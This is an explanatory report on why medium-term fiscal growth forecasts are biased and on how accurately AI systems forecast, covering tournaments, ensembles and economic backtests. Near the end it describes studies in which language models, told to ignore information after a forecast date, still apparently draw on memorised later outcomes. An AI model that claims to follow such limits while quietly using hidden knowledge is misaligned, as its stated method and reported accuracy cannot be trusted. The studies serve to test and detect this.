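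Outside IMF lending programmes, small planned adjustments had no clear link with optimism. For large adjustments, each point of GDP of planned tightening went with about 0.1 points more optimism about growth that year. The figure was roughly a quarter of a point in countries with an IMF programme, but the extra effect there is only weakly significant and disappears when the sample is split into the years before and after the financial crisis. The effect of large adjustments appears in both periods. Separately, optimism rose by about 0.2 points for each further year ahead, which adds up to a full point by year five.

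Ismail and colleagues think that forecasters probably underestimate the fiscal multiplier, the amount by which output falls for each unit of budget tightening. If a government plans to tighten by 2% of GDP, a forecaster who assumes a multiplier of 0.5 takes one point off growth. If the true multiplier is 1, growth falls by two points and the forecast is one point too high. Early cuts may fall on wasteful spending and do little damage, while later ones reach services that the economy depends on. This would explain why forecasts are more optimistic for large adjustments than for small ones.

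In support, Ismail and colleagues found that over-optimistic growth forecasts were associated with the tightening governments carried out, not just the tightening they planned. A more accurate forecaster could remove this part of the error by using a better multiplier. But they also mention that a harsh programme may need an over-optimistic growth forecast to look workable when the IMF's board approves it. In that case motive would again explain the error, and their data cannot separate the two explanations.

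The choice of multiplier matters for current plans. In November 2025, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) projected that UK borrowing would fall from 4.5% of GDP in 2025–26 to 1.9% in 2030–31, with more of the reduction in the later years than it had projected in March. In a chapter on its multipliers in its June 2026 evaluation, the OBR examines its October 2024 forecast of growth in 2025, which was too high. Anyone judging such a plan should check which multiplier the growth forecast assumes and recalculate growth with a higher one.

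A better multiplier does nothing about the plan's other condition, that ministers carry out the tightening they have announced.

### Holding on to an old trend

Shrinking forecasts towards a historical average goes wrong when the average has changed. British output per hour grew by 2.1% a year from 1998 to 2007, by 0.6% from 2010 to 2019 and by 0.4% from 2020 to 2024, on the data available in late 2025. The OBR kept expecting a recovery, and productivity growth kept falling short of its forecasts. The largest of the downgrades that followed came in November 2017, when the OBR decided to give more weight to the years since the financial crisis, and a smaller one came in March 2020 (Resolution Foundation, *Trend setters*, 2025).

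In November 2025 the OBR lowered its assumption for medium-term productivity growth again, by 0.3 points to 1.0% a year. Its earlier view had been that underlying efficiency growth would return to a rate halfway between its averages before and after the crisis, and the first figures after the pandemic seemed to agree. Later figures did not. With the pandemic and the energy crisis receding, the OBR judged that a strong rebound was now less likely and that the weakness had lasting causes. Among them were:

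- trade that has stopped growing as a share of GDP and should shrink with new tariffs and the continuing effects of Brexit
- slower growth in finance, manufacturing and information technology, which had led the earlier boom
- an ageing population, which moves workers into health and social care, where measured productivity is lower.

It still expected some pick-up, including 0.2 points from artificial intelligence by the fifth year.

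A better forecaster might not have made the cut much sooner. In 2025, before the downgrade, the think tank IPPR's *Navigating in the fog* pointed out that the latest productivity data exactly matched the OBR's March forecast, and that the Bank of England had just raised its own estimate to within about 0.1 points of the OBR's. *Budget 2026* (Van Reenen, 2026) reports that the Office for National Statistics now estimates that output per hour has grown twice as fast since the financial crisis as it previously thought, or about half as fast as before the crisis. If the pre-crisis rate is still near 2%, the OBR's new assumption is close to the revised average, and a forecaster who had fully trusted the old data would have cut too far.

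In Germany the case for a better forecaster is stronger. Heinemann found that planners treated every slowdown as temporary, so recent growth had no effect on their deficit projections two or more years ahead. They also did not adjust the next plan for the previous year's forecast error, even though deficits four years ahead turned out larger than planned in 28 years out of 32. The average shortfall was 0.6% of GDP. Any forecaster who kept a record of past errors could have corrected for this bias. After 1990, assuming that the deficit would stay at its last recorded share of GDP did about as well as the plan one and three years ahead and clearly better two and four years ahead.

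Slow revision and extrapolation need opposite corrections. After several unusual years, a forecaster has to decide whether growth will return to its old average or has settled at a new one, and the few data points available are consistent with both. The OBR notes that such eras are easier to identify in hindsight. A more accurate forecaster would sometimes recognise a lasting change earlier, but it would also sometimes mistake a temporary change for a lasting one.

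Even a correct forecast of trend productivity may not change the budget forecast much. On its own, the 2025 productivity downgrade could have lowered UK revenue in 2029–30 by about £16 billion, but the forecast for revenue before new policies rose by £16 billion. The OBR had also raised its forecasts for inflation and wages, and it estimates that wages are taxed at an effective rate of about 40%, compared with 17% for profits.

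### Shocks that nobody forecast

In March 2026, the OBR's *Other news* page described its new forecast as little changed from November. By October, energy prices had risen sharply, and the OBR expected higher inflation, lower growth in 2027 and more borrowing (Hall-Strutt, 2026, *Rising energy prices and interest rates drive higher government borrowing*). *Budget 26* (Investment Week, 2026) reported that war in the Middle East had cut the government's margin against its main fiscal rule by more than £8 billion, to £15 billion. An economic model using data from November 2025 would not have included that war.

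Shocks like this account for much of the error at longer horizons. The median gap between the OBR's four-year-ahead forecast of borrowing and actual borrowing is £54 billion, and the OBR attributes the large gaps mostly to unforeseen shocks and the government's response to them. By comparison, the margin in the November 2025 plan was £22 billion. Shocks also spread between countries. Ismail and colleagues found that when the IMF overestimated growth in a country's trading partners by one percentage point, it overestimated the country's own growth by about 0.4 points.

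A better forecaster cannot predict when the next shock will come, but it can allow for the average effect of shocks. Central forecasts are normally too high on average because they leave out occasional slumps. The forecaster can lower the central figure or show a wider range below it than above it. Either would give ministers a reason to plan for a larger margin, which is the only protection against shocks that the plan can contain.

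### Whether independent bodies and experts reduce the bias

Making forecasters independent should remove the political motive for bias but not the other causes of error, and the evidence broadly fits. The OBR has typically been more accurate than the Treasury was before it, but it still overestimated productivity for 15 years without ministers pressing it to.

Chile has used independent forecasts in its budget since 2000, and Frankel and Schreger think this explains why its budget forecasts avoided optimism even in booms. In their data, Chile's budget balance one year ahead turned out 0.9% of GDP better than forecast. But its growth forecasts were 0.35 points too high, more than the private average, so caution about growth cannot fully explain the budget result. For Canada, private budget forecasts were almost as pessimistic as the official ones, which looks more like a run of good luck that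 surprised every forecaster than the effect of an institution.

Forecasts made outside national governments are not reliably better either. Merola and Pérez, cited by Frankel and Schreger, found that the European Commission's budget forecasts were no better than those of national governments and were open to the same political influences. Frankel and Schreger add that countries can press the IMF and the OECD before they publish. In some countries, private forecasters are no better than the government. One year ahead, they overestimated the UK budget balance by 1.5% of GDP, while the government overestimated it by 0.5%, although differences between financial and calendar years make the comparison less exact.

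Outside experts help little when they start from the government's numbers. In Germany, a working party that includes research institutes and the central bank estimates tax revenue, but it takes its growth assumptions from the government. Heinemann found that the tax projections were the worst in the financial plan. Four years ahead, they were too high by about 0.5% of GDP on average, and their typical error was nearly twice that of a forecast that repeated the last recorded tax share. Growth forecasts for three years ahead were about 0.7 percentage points too high over the same decades. Heinemann concluded that an independent institution should produce all the plan's projections.

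It follows that an independent body should choose the growth forecast as well as the tax estimates, publish its past errors and correct for them. The table shows what a more accurate forecast could add in each case.

| Cause | Evidence that identifies it | Would a more accurate forecast remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive to show a smaller deficit | Frankel and Schreger: euro-area governments avoided forecasting deficits above 3%, and private forecasters did not | No, unless the government has to use it or explain why it does not |
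| Projecting recent growth forward | Ho and Mauro: forecasts of 3.1% where past patterns implied 2.0% | Largely, and simple shrinkage does much of the work |
| Underestimating the cost of planned tightening | Ismail and colleagues: more optimism about growth where planned tightening was large | Partly, through better multipliers, but it cannot tell whether ministers will carry out the plan |
| Holding on to an old trend | Office for Budget Responsibility: repeated downgrades of UK productivity growth. Heinemann: German plans that did not respond to past errors | Partly, by correcting for past errors, but real changes of trend are hard to recognise and the data may be revised |
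| Shocks | Office for Budget Responsibility: a median miss of £54 billion on borrowing four years ahead, mostly from shocks and the response to them | No, but it can allow for their average cost and show a wider range |

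## How well AI systems forecast, and what the tests leave out

A forecaster that corrected for past errors, allowed for the average cost of shocks and sometimes spotted a change of trend would improve many medium-term plans. Most evidence on whether AI systems forecast well enough to do this comes from public tournaments, where they compete with people to answer hundreds of questions about prices, elections, wars and sport. In 2026 the best systems roughly caught up with the best human forecasters in two of these tournaments. But tournament questions have shorter horizons than medium-term plans, and their answers depend much less on government decisions.

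### Scoring a forecast

Tournament forecasters usually state probabilities, such as a 70% chance that a country's economy will grow by more than 1.5% next year. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The example forecast would score (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if growth exceeds 1.5% and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions, and always saying 50% gives a score of 0.25.

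Exaggerating confidence worsens a forecaster's average score. If the true chance of an event is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% will score 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 on average. One who says 90% will average 0.25, the same as one who says 50%. Even a forecaster who knows the true chance cannot average less than 0.21 on questions like this one, so a poor score can come from hard questions as well as from poor forecasting.

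Some leaderboards convert the Brier score into an index by subtracting its square root from 1 and multiplying by 100. Perfect foresight scores 100, and always saying 50% scores 50. Superforecasters, people with proven forecasting records, score 68.9 on one such index. Harford (2026) explains in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that a forecaster would get the same score by giving a 68.9% chance to each of a series of events that all then happened.

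### How ForecastBench and FutureEval work

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, runs a tournament called ForecastBench. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) describes its design. Every two weeks the institute issues 500 yes-or-no questions about events that have not yet happened, so no model can have learned the answers in training.

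A program generates half of the questions, called dataset questions, from data series such as interest rates, share prices and counts of riots. One was whether a measure of expected US inflation over 30 years would be higher a year later. The other half, called market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, where many people bet on an event or estimate its probability. One was whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 casualties among uniformed personnel within four months.

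Entrants join at different times and so answer different questions. To compare them, the institute adjusts each score for the difficulty of the question. For market questions, it measures difficulty by the Brier score of the market price. For dataset questions, it estimates difficulty from how other forecasters did. The comparison with superforecasters depends heavily on this adjustment, because they took part only once, in July 2024.

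Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, collects new human forecasts for each round of its tournament, FutureEval. Developers enter forecasting agents, called bots, and ten professionals with strong records on the platform answer a sample of the same questions. In the spring 2026 round, Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions, 99 of which the professionals also answered. About a third of the questions asked for a number, such as the average US petrol price in April. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots had to answer in the last hour and a half of that period and could not see the professionals' forecasts.

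Metaculus compares a team of bots with the team of professionals using a head-to-head score. It divides the probability the bots gave to what actually happened by the probability the professionals gave, takes the natural logarithm, and multiplies by 100. If the bots gave 60% to an event that occurred and the professionals gave 70%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.6/0.7), or about −15. A score of zero means the teams were equally accurate.

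### Where the best systems stand

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores of the ten best bots against the professionals in every round that compared them. The last column converts each score into the probability the bots gave the actual outcome relative to the probability the professionals gave it, averaged over the questions.

| Round | Bot team's score | Bots' probability for the actual outcome |
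|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower |

The summer gap of 0.26 points has a p-value of 0.935, so two equally good teams would differ by at least this much through luck in about 94% of such tournaments. That alone does not show that the teams are equal, because a small sample can hide a real gap. But the spring round had a 95% confidence interval of −4.9 to +2.4, and even at its lower end the bots gave only about 5% less probability to the outcome than the professionals did. A gap like the one in 2025 is therefore very unlikely to have persisted.

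The best human forecasters are still ahead of the bots. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer round, down from nine in the spring.

Part of the improvement came from newer models, and part from the way developers use them. In mid-2025 a bot that sent one standard prompt to a language model finished second out of 96. By spring 2026 the best bot of that kind came 18th out of 173, behind agents that searched repeatedly and combined several forecasts. A ministry that typed a question into a chatbot would not be using the kind of system that matched the professionals.

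Results on ForecastBench moved the same way. In October 2025 Bastani and colleagues found that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had an adjusted Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters. They projected that AI would catch up in November 2026, but by July 2026 several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best came from Cassi AI (p = 0.41), followed by systems from xAI and Google DeepMind (p between 0.14 and 0.16). Seventeen entries also ranked above superforecasters on a preliminary table that covered only dataset questions. The institute said the results fit equality better than an AI lead, because the margins of error overlap so much.

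Harford reported similar results in the autumn. The best AI systems scored 68.8 on the index, superforecasters 68.9, ordinary people 62.8, and language models without special tuning just over 61.

The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

### What ensembles add, and where they fail

The same model can give quite different answers to the same question. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, ran a forecasting agent five times on one question. Every run started at 50%, but the runs diverged as their searches turned up different evidence, and the final forecasts had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Averaging runs cancels some of this noise. Across 400 questions, the agent's accuracy rose as Murphy averaged more runs, up to the five tested.

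Averaging helps much less if the forecasts share errors. Suppose each forecast typically misses by 10 points and the errors have a correlation of 0.6, perhaps because the models read the same news. The average of n forecasts then typically misses by 10 × √(0.6 + 0.4/n) points. That is 8.2 points with five forecasts, 8.0 with ten and 7.8 with 274. If the errors were unrelated, averaging five forecasts would reduce the typical miss to 4.5 points. The variety of the forecasts therefore matters more than their number. *AI forecasting in 2026* (Metaculus, 2026) reviews Metaculus' own studies and outside research, and recommends combining three to seven runs from different families of models. Some developers deliberately include a weaker model because it makes different mistakes from the others.

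This arithmetic implies that a large ensemble should never do worse than a small one, but it assumes all the members are equally good. In the summer round of FutureEval, the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, and all 274 bots together scored −12.08. In the spring round, two bots did better than one, teams of up to ten did about equally well, and larger teams did worse. On yes-or-no questions, the team forecast is the median of its members' forecasts, so once mediocre bots outnumber good ones, the team's forecast is mediocre too. Many of the entrants were also near-copies of one another. Metaculus ran 65 of the spring bots, all with the same prompt and some with older models.

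Metaculus chose the ten best bots by ranking them on questions that the professionals did not answer, then compared them with the professionals on the other questions. This was fair, because choosing the ten that did best on the shared questions would have overstated their skill. But the method requires enough resolved questions to rank the bots on. Metaculus had about 200 within a few months, whereas a ministry choosing among models for forecasts five years ahead has almost none.

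The best way to combine the members' forecasts is less clear. Metaculus reports that the forecasting agent AIA Forecaster did better when a supervising model read several agents' reasoning and settled their disagreements. Murphy tried a version of this and found it less accurate than a plain average. Until someone resolves this, the plain average has the advantage that an outsider can check it.

No ensemble removes an error that all its members share, such as a bias learned from over-optimistic growth forecasts.

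### Objections to the claim of parity

A week after the institute announced its result, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, pointed out in *Not So Fast* (July 2026) that the institute was comparing constantly improving AI systems with human forecasts from July 2024. The superforecasters had worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, although discussion and updating are central to their method and experiments have found that teams do better than individuals. The institute accepts part of this criticism, saying that its comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time.

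FutureEval answers much of the objection. Its professionals are new to each round's questions and can read each other's forecasts and comments, yet they led by only a fraction of a point in the summer. Good Judgment's reply cited Metaculus's finding that professionals led "by a large margin" in every quarterly contest. That was true of the rounds up to mid-2025, but Metaculus published the much closer spring result in September, after the reply appeared.

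Doubts about what ForecastBench's market questions measure are harder to answer. On the main leaderboard, entrants see a recent market price for each of these questions, and a model can do well by repeating it. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared the forecasts of 527 entrants with the market price. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price, and none was significantly more accurate after correcting for the number of tests. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. The comparison slightly disadvantages entrants, because it uses the price on the day forecasts were due, ten days newer than the one they had seen. But repeating the older price would still have earned 70.9 on the index, matching or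 beating three-quarters of the leaderboard. The institute's own simple models averaged 68.1 when given the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than forecasting 50% every time.

In defence of the institute's claim, the superforecasters saw the prices too, and their lead over the market also fails the corrected test. A market price is hard to beat, especially as half of the questions have a price within five percentage points of certainty. Dominus accepts that AI systems can match superforecasters without either group clearly beating the market. However, an analysis by Vaticinus Research, *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), suggests that the two groups differ. Across 25 rounds, leading models added close to nothing to the price, and newer, larger models added no more. Superforecasters added over ten times as much, but human forecasts were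 available for only one round.

The *Financial Times* ran a related test on the US central bank's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment's summary, an AI system matched the market and, by its own account, relied heavily on trackers of market expectations. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters were certain of a cut, the market was slightly less sure, and the AI was less sure still. The bank did cut rates, but one decision is little evidence of skill.

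Dataset questions are a better guide for a finance ministry because, like a plan's forecast of the 2030 deficit, they have no market price to copy. Murphy compared several agents with a baseline that gave each type of dataset question its historical frequency. His own agent scored 62.7 on the index against the baseline's 58.3. xAI's agent also beat the baseline clearly, but two others, including Cassi's, did not. These results come from a backtest, but Murphy checked the search results for information from after the forecast date and found it in about 1.5% of them. AI systems can therefore improve on historical frequencies without a market price to start from, at least over the seven to 90 days that his questions covered.

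### From months to years

Budget forecasters need to predict the fifth year of a plan, but tournaments produce little evidence about how accurate AI systems are that far ahead. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, ForecastBench's questions look from a week to ten years ahead, but only resolved questions affect the scores. The questions in FutureEval's spring round opened between January and April, and all resolved by May.

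Over a few months, things mostly stay as they are. Two-thirds of the spring round's yes-or-no questions resolved as "no", and Metaculus reminds the model in its standard prompt that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. This is sound advice for predicting whether a company will list its shares by March, but it is riskier over five years, as British forecasters found when productivity growth failed to return to its old rate.

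Forecasters with good records can miss a break in a trend, as they have with AI progress. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points out that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year. AI had solved one by late November.

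The tests also use different kinds of questions from those a ministry needs answered. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), the technical report on that agent, criticises the live tests for including questions about chess ratings and podcast rankings. ForecastBench had only yes-or-no questions in 2025, so nobody could enter a numerical forecast of GDP growth, and the institute did not plan to add questions about ranges until autumn 2026. Tests on growth and inflation figures are more direct evidence than either tournament.

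A model that forecasts well on one subject may forecast poorly on another. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) tested several families of models on events that happened after their training data ended. Giving the models news articles made them more accurate on some subjects and less accurate on others. The models put too much weight on rumours and recent events, and sometimes strayed from a question's definitions. That last mistake would matter in a budget, where "debt" or "spending" can refer to several measures. Definitions cause trouble even for specialists. Metaculus annulled 30 of the spring round's 327 questions.

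Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) of the Forecasting Research Institute tested forecasts over longer horizons in *ForecastBench-Sim*, using Freeciv, a strategy game in which several civilisations build cities, raise money and fight. They gave models a report on a game at turn 60, asked about later turns, and then let the game run on. Nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the newest now about a year old, had an average Brier score of 0.205 for questions 30 turns ahead, 0.287 at 150 turns and 0.264 at 210. The last two scores are worse than the 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%, so at those horizons the models were too often confident and wrong. Their errors came from forecasting, since they could read the reports almost perfectly.

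The low end of the models' ranges was too high, a fault that would matter more to a finance ministry. The models gave a figure that each civilisation's treasury should fall below only 10% of the time, but at the longest horizons about half the outcomes fell below it. A government that sized its safety margin from such ranges would run out of margin about five times as often as it expected. A game with fixed rules and computer-controlled players is a crude stand-in for an economy. The study also does not show that people would do better than the models, since ten people who tried some of the questions did no better than an uninformed guess.

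Matching the best human forecasters would also help less at long horizons than at short ones, because even the IMF's growth forecasts for three to five years ahead are often no more accurate than a country's past average.

### Forecasts that depend on policy

Nearly all tournament questions are unconditional and ask only what will happen. A plan needs conditional forecasts, such as the deficit in 2030 if current policy continues, or growth next year if the government raises taxes. Alexander, who spoke with researchers at the institute, reports that they had tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The systems did not seem to fully understand conditional questions. The researchers expected gradual improvement and thought that AI was still worse at this than top superforecasters, but they would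 not guess how it compared with an average intelligent person. They expected a better measurement within a few months. Several companies already sell conditional forecasts.

A small experiment by Lee and colleagues shows what such a failure can look like. They saved a game, changed one thing, such as a civilisation's form of government, and ran the altered game to see what followed. They then told the models about the change and asked for new forecasts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on the unaltered game. Adding an "if" clause that changed nothing left its score almost the same, at 0.165. When the clause described a real change of government, the score worsened to 0.360. The model therefore did worse because it misjudged what the change would do, not because the conditional wording confused it.

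Across nine models, knowing about the change moved the forecasts slightly closer to the truth on average, but most of the error remained. Lee and colleagues present this as a demonstration. It covered only two kinds of change, and the test of wording used only one model. If the same pattern held for budgets, a model told about a large tax rise would lower its growth forecast but could still be far from the actual figure.

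Conditional forecasts can also mislead governments about the effects of a policy. Governments often cut spending because the economy is already in trouble, so years with large cuts tend to have weak growth even if the cuts do little harm. A forecaster asked what growth will be if the government cuts spending may correctly predict weak growth, but the finance ministry wants to know how much of the weakness the cuts would cause. Alexander suggests asking an AI system for a separate forecast under every combination of the other relevant conditions, such as the state of the economy and the oil price, and then comparing cases that differ only in the policy. Ten yes-or-no conditions would produce 1,024 combinations, too many for people to forecast but manageable for a machine. At least one company does something like this, but nobody has studied how well it works.

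These forecasts are hard to score because a government that raises taxes cannot observe what would have happened if it had not. Even forecasts that assume current policy will continue are hard to check, because policy usually changes before a plan ends. The effects of those changes must be estimated and removed from the actual results, so a model's score is only as reliable as those estimates.

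## How accurate language models are on growth and inflation

Economists, many of them at central banks, have tested how well language models forecast growth and inflation, the figures that matter most to a medium-term plan. When the models forecast years that had already passed, they usually did about as well as professional forecasters. In live tests, where the actual figures were not yet known, results ranged from matching the professionals to producing forecasts that barely changed as new data arrived. None of these studies has scored a live forecast for more than about a year ahead.

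### Backtests against professional forecasters

In a backtest, a model forecasts past periods whose outcomes are already known, so economists can test decades of forecasts without waiting for results. Hansen, Horton and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to imitate the panel of about forty economists whom the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia surveys every quarter. They collected details of the panellists' education, jobs and employers from public sources and told the model to answer as each person. Each request also included the economic data available on the survey date and the panel's median forecasts from the previous survey. For every survey from 1999 to 2023, the model forecast more than 20 US variables for the current quarter and the next four.

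The model's forecasts of real GDP and unemployment were closer to the actual figures than the human panel's in 63–81% of surveys. Its advantage on other variables was often small. For example, its forecasts of the interest rate on three-month US government debt four quarters ahead missed by an average of 1.15 percentage points, compared with 1.21 for the panel. For the current quarter, neither the model nor the panel was clearly better.

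Hansen and colleagues describe this as superior accuracy at medium and long horizons, but their longest horizon is four quarters. Most of this literature likewise uses "long horizon" to mean about a year, while medium-term government plans cover three to five years.

The model's accuracy depended heavily on the human forecasts in its instructions. When the economists removed the personal profiles, the current data and the panel's earlier median forecasts, its error in forecasting real GDP rose by 53% four quarters ahead and more than sevenfold for the current quarter. A finance ministry in a country without a regular survey of forecasters should not expect the same accuracy.

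*Prompting for Policy* (Iadisernia and Camassa, 2025) reports a larger experiment for the euro area. The researchers selected 2,368 experts on European monetary policy from a collection of 370 million invented biographies. GPT-4o then answered the European Central Bank's quarterly survey as each of these experts, for all 50 rounds from early 2013 to mid-2025. The prompt included the latest data, the bank's most recent policy statement and the human panel's medians from the previous round.

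The table compares the model's median forecast with the human panel's median forecast for the rounds up to 2023. The figures are the average size of the forecast errors, whether too high or too low, in percentage points.

| Horizon | Growth, model | Growth, panel | Inflation, model | Inflation, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current year | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Next year | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
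| Two years ahead | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Four to five years ahead | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The model was clearly more accurate than the panel in only one of these eight comparisons, growth two years ahead. But the panel's forecasts of growth two years ahead were closer to the actual figure slightly more often (28% of the time, against 26% for the model; the rest were ties). The model's lead therefore seems to come from a few rounds in which the panel missed badly. The pandemic most likely caused those misses, and GPT-4o's training data covered that period.

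The invented biographies made no measurable difference to accuracy. When Iadisernia and Camassa ran 100 forecasts per round without them, the typical error changed by 0.01 points, well within what chance would produce. Even with the biographies, the model's answers for growth in the next year had a standard deviation of only about 0.05 points, compared with 0.26 among the human forecasters, so an average of 2,368 answers is hardly better than a single one. Hansen and colleagues found that removing their panellists' real profiles raised the error on GDP by 4–15%, but for most variables the increase was too small to distinguish from chance.

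### Models trained on numbers instead of text

Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models*, tested time-series models, which share much of their design with language models but learn from numbers. They predict the next values of a series from its past values, much as a language model continues a sentence.

Carriero and colleagues compared six of these models with standard econometric methods on 120 monthly US series, including output, prices and interest rates. The forecasts were for one to 12 months ahead and covered 1985 to 2019. The benchmark was a simple autoregression, which predicts each series from its own latest value. Only three of the six models, Amazon's Chronos, Salesforce's Moirai and Google's TimesFM, could compete with it.

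The table shows forecast errors 12 months ahead, divided by the benchmark's errors, so a figure below 1 means the forecast was more accurate than the benchmark. A Bayesian vector autoregression forecasts many series together from their recent values, and a factor model adds a summary of what the series have in common.

| Method | Typical (median) series | Worst series |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian vector autoregression | 0.999 | 1.16 |
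| Factor model | 0.999 | 1.13 |
| Chronos | 0.993 | 1.08 |
| Moirai (large version) | 1.001 | 1.32 |
| TimesFM | 1.001 | 1.44 |

A year ahead, no method beat the simple benchmark by as much as 1% on the typical series. The gains were larger at short horizons, about 4% for Chronos one month ahead. The methods differed more in their worst results. On one series, LagLlama, one of the three weaker time-series models, had one-month-ahead errors seven times the benchmark's. Carriero and colleagues reduced these large errors by running the vector autoregression first and using a time-series model only to predict its remaining errors. This cut TimesFM's worst one-month-ahead result from 1.48 times the benchmark to 1.15.

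Carriero and colleagues gained little from training the models further on economic data, but economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, had more success. They trained Moirai further on the bank's macroeconomic data and called the result BISTRO. *BISTRO* (2026), their article in the bank's quarterly review, reports that the model forecast inflation up to a year ahead more accurately than an autoregression in most cases, with the largest gains at longer horizons. Results were mixed for advanced economies outside the United States and the euro area, partly because of large errors for the United Kingdom and New Zealand in 2023–24.

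The economists also showed that BISTRO would have projected persistently high US inflation from mid-2021, when the autoregression projected a return to the historical average. But BISTRO's training data included that period. The economists reply that the data contained monthly inflation figures without a label, and that a model that had memorised the series would have reproduced the surge exactly, but partial memory could still have helped. Their main comparison is fairer because they kept 1995, 2005, 2015 and 2023–24 out of the training data. However, that data ran to 2022, so only the 2023–24 test required BISTRO to forecast years later than all its training data.

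If a finance ministry describes a tax cut that parliament passed yesterday, a language model can take it into account. A time-series model accepts only numbers, though these can include an assumed path for another variable. BISTRO's inflation forecasts changed sensibly with assumed oil prices, and a large price rise had a more than proportional effect. But when given an assumed rise in interest rates, BISTRO forecast higher inflation, because central banks have usually raised rates when inflation was high. Forecasts that assume spending cuts can go wrong in the same way.

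### How contamination distorts a backtest

Contamination occurs when a model's training data or searches contain information about the outcome it is meant to forecast. It can reverse a ranking even if it affects only a few forecasts. Suppose a language model misses growth by 1.5 points on average without such information, and a human panel misses by 1.4. If the training data reduces the model's miss to 0.5 points in three years out of ten, its average miss falls to 1.2 and it appears to beat the panel.

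*Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025), a Federal Reserve study, measured how much US economic history Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 could reproduce without searching. For the 2010s, its typical error was 0.07 percentage points for quarterly unemployment and 0.15 points for inflation, so it had nearly memorised both. For quarterly GDP growth, expressed as an annual rate, the error was about one point. The model missed many quarter-to-quarter swings but reproduced most of the booms and recessions. Remembering these is enough to spoil a backtest of annual growth, because the hardest part of forecasting annual growth is foreseeing a recession.

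The model's growth figures also blended the first published estimates with later revisions. When Crane and colleagues asked it for the revised figures, its answers behaved like a weighted average of about 40% first estimates and 60% revised ones. A forecaster working at the time would have had only the first estimates.

Economists usually try to prevent contamination by telling the model to ignore everything after the forecast date. Crane and colleagues gave Claude this instruction and asked for forecasts one quarter ahead. Its errors were only modestly larger than when it could use everything it had learned, including the actual figures. Forecasting should be much less accurate than recalling the figures, so the instruction probably did not work fully. The researchers also found signs that unexpected growth in the following quarter affected the model's figure for the current quarter. This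 effect appeared only after they controlled for other influences, and they call the evidence preliminary.

Hansen and colleagues relied partly on the same kind of instruction. They also asked GPT-4o mini to recall past data, and its error on real GDP was 38 times its forecasting error for the current quarter. This makes exact memorisation unlikely. But a model that cannot reproduce the level of GDP in 2009 may still have learned that there was a recession. One result could reflect this kind of hindsight. While US interest rates were near zero after the financial crisis, the human panel forecast that rates would rise within a year. The model's forecasts stayed near zero until 2015, when rates did rise. A model that projected the latest interest rate forward would have produced a similar pattern, so this result does not prove contamination.

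### The fake date tests

Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, proposed a way to check whether a model follows the instruction to ignore later information. Both work at Russia's central bank. Their first test has five steps:

1. Choose a past date, such as 15 May 2005, and give the model the economic figures of that time: a US interest rate of 3.0%, growth of 3.6% and inflation of 3.5%.
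2. Tell the model to use no other knowledge of the world after May 2002, three years earlier, and ask for the interest rate in May 2006. Repeat the request 100 times, because the answers vary.
3. Change only the dates. The model now reads that today is 15 February 2030 and has to forecast the interest rate in February 2031. The economic figures and the 2002 limit stay the same.
4. Compare the two sets of 100 forecasts. A model that follows the instruction has the same evidence in both cases, so the two sets should look alike.
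5. Repeat the comparison for other past dates and other variables.

Eliseev and Seleznev did this for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, with forecasts of the US interest rate, inflation and real growth one year ahead. They tested Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1, which anyone can download. All three models failed on every variable. After a correction for the number of comparisons, the probability of such large differences arising by chance was below 1% in every case.

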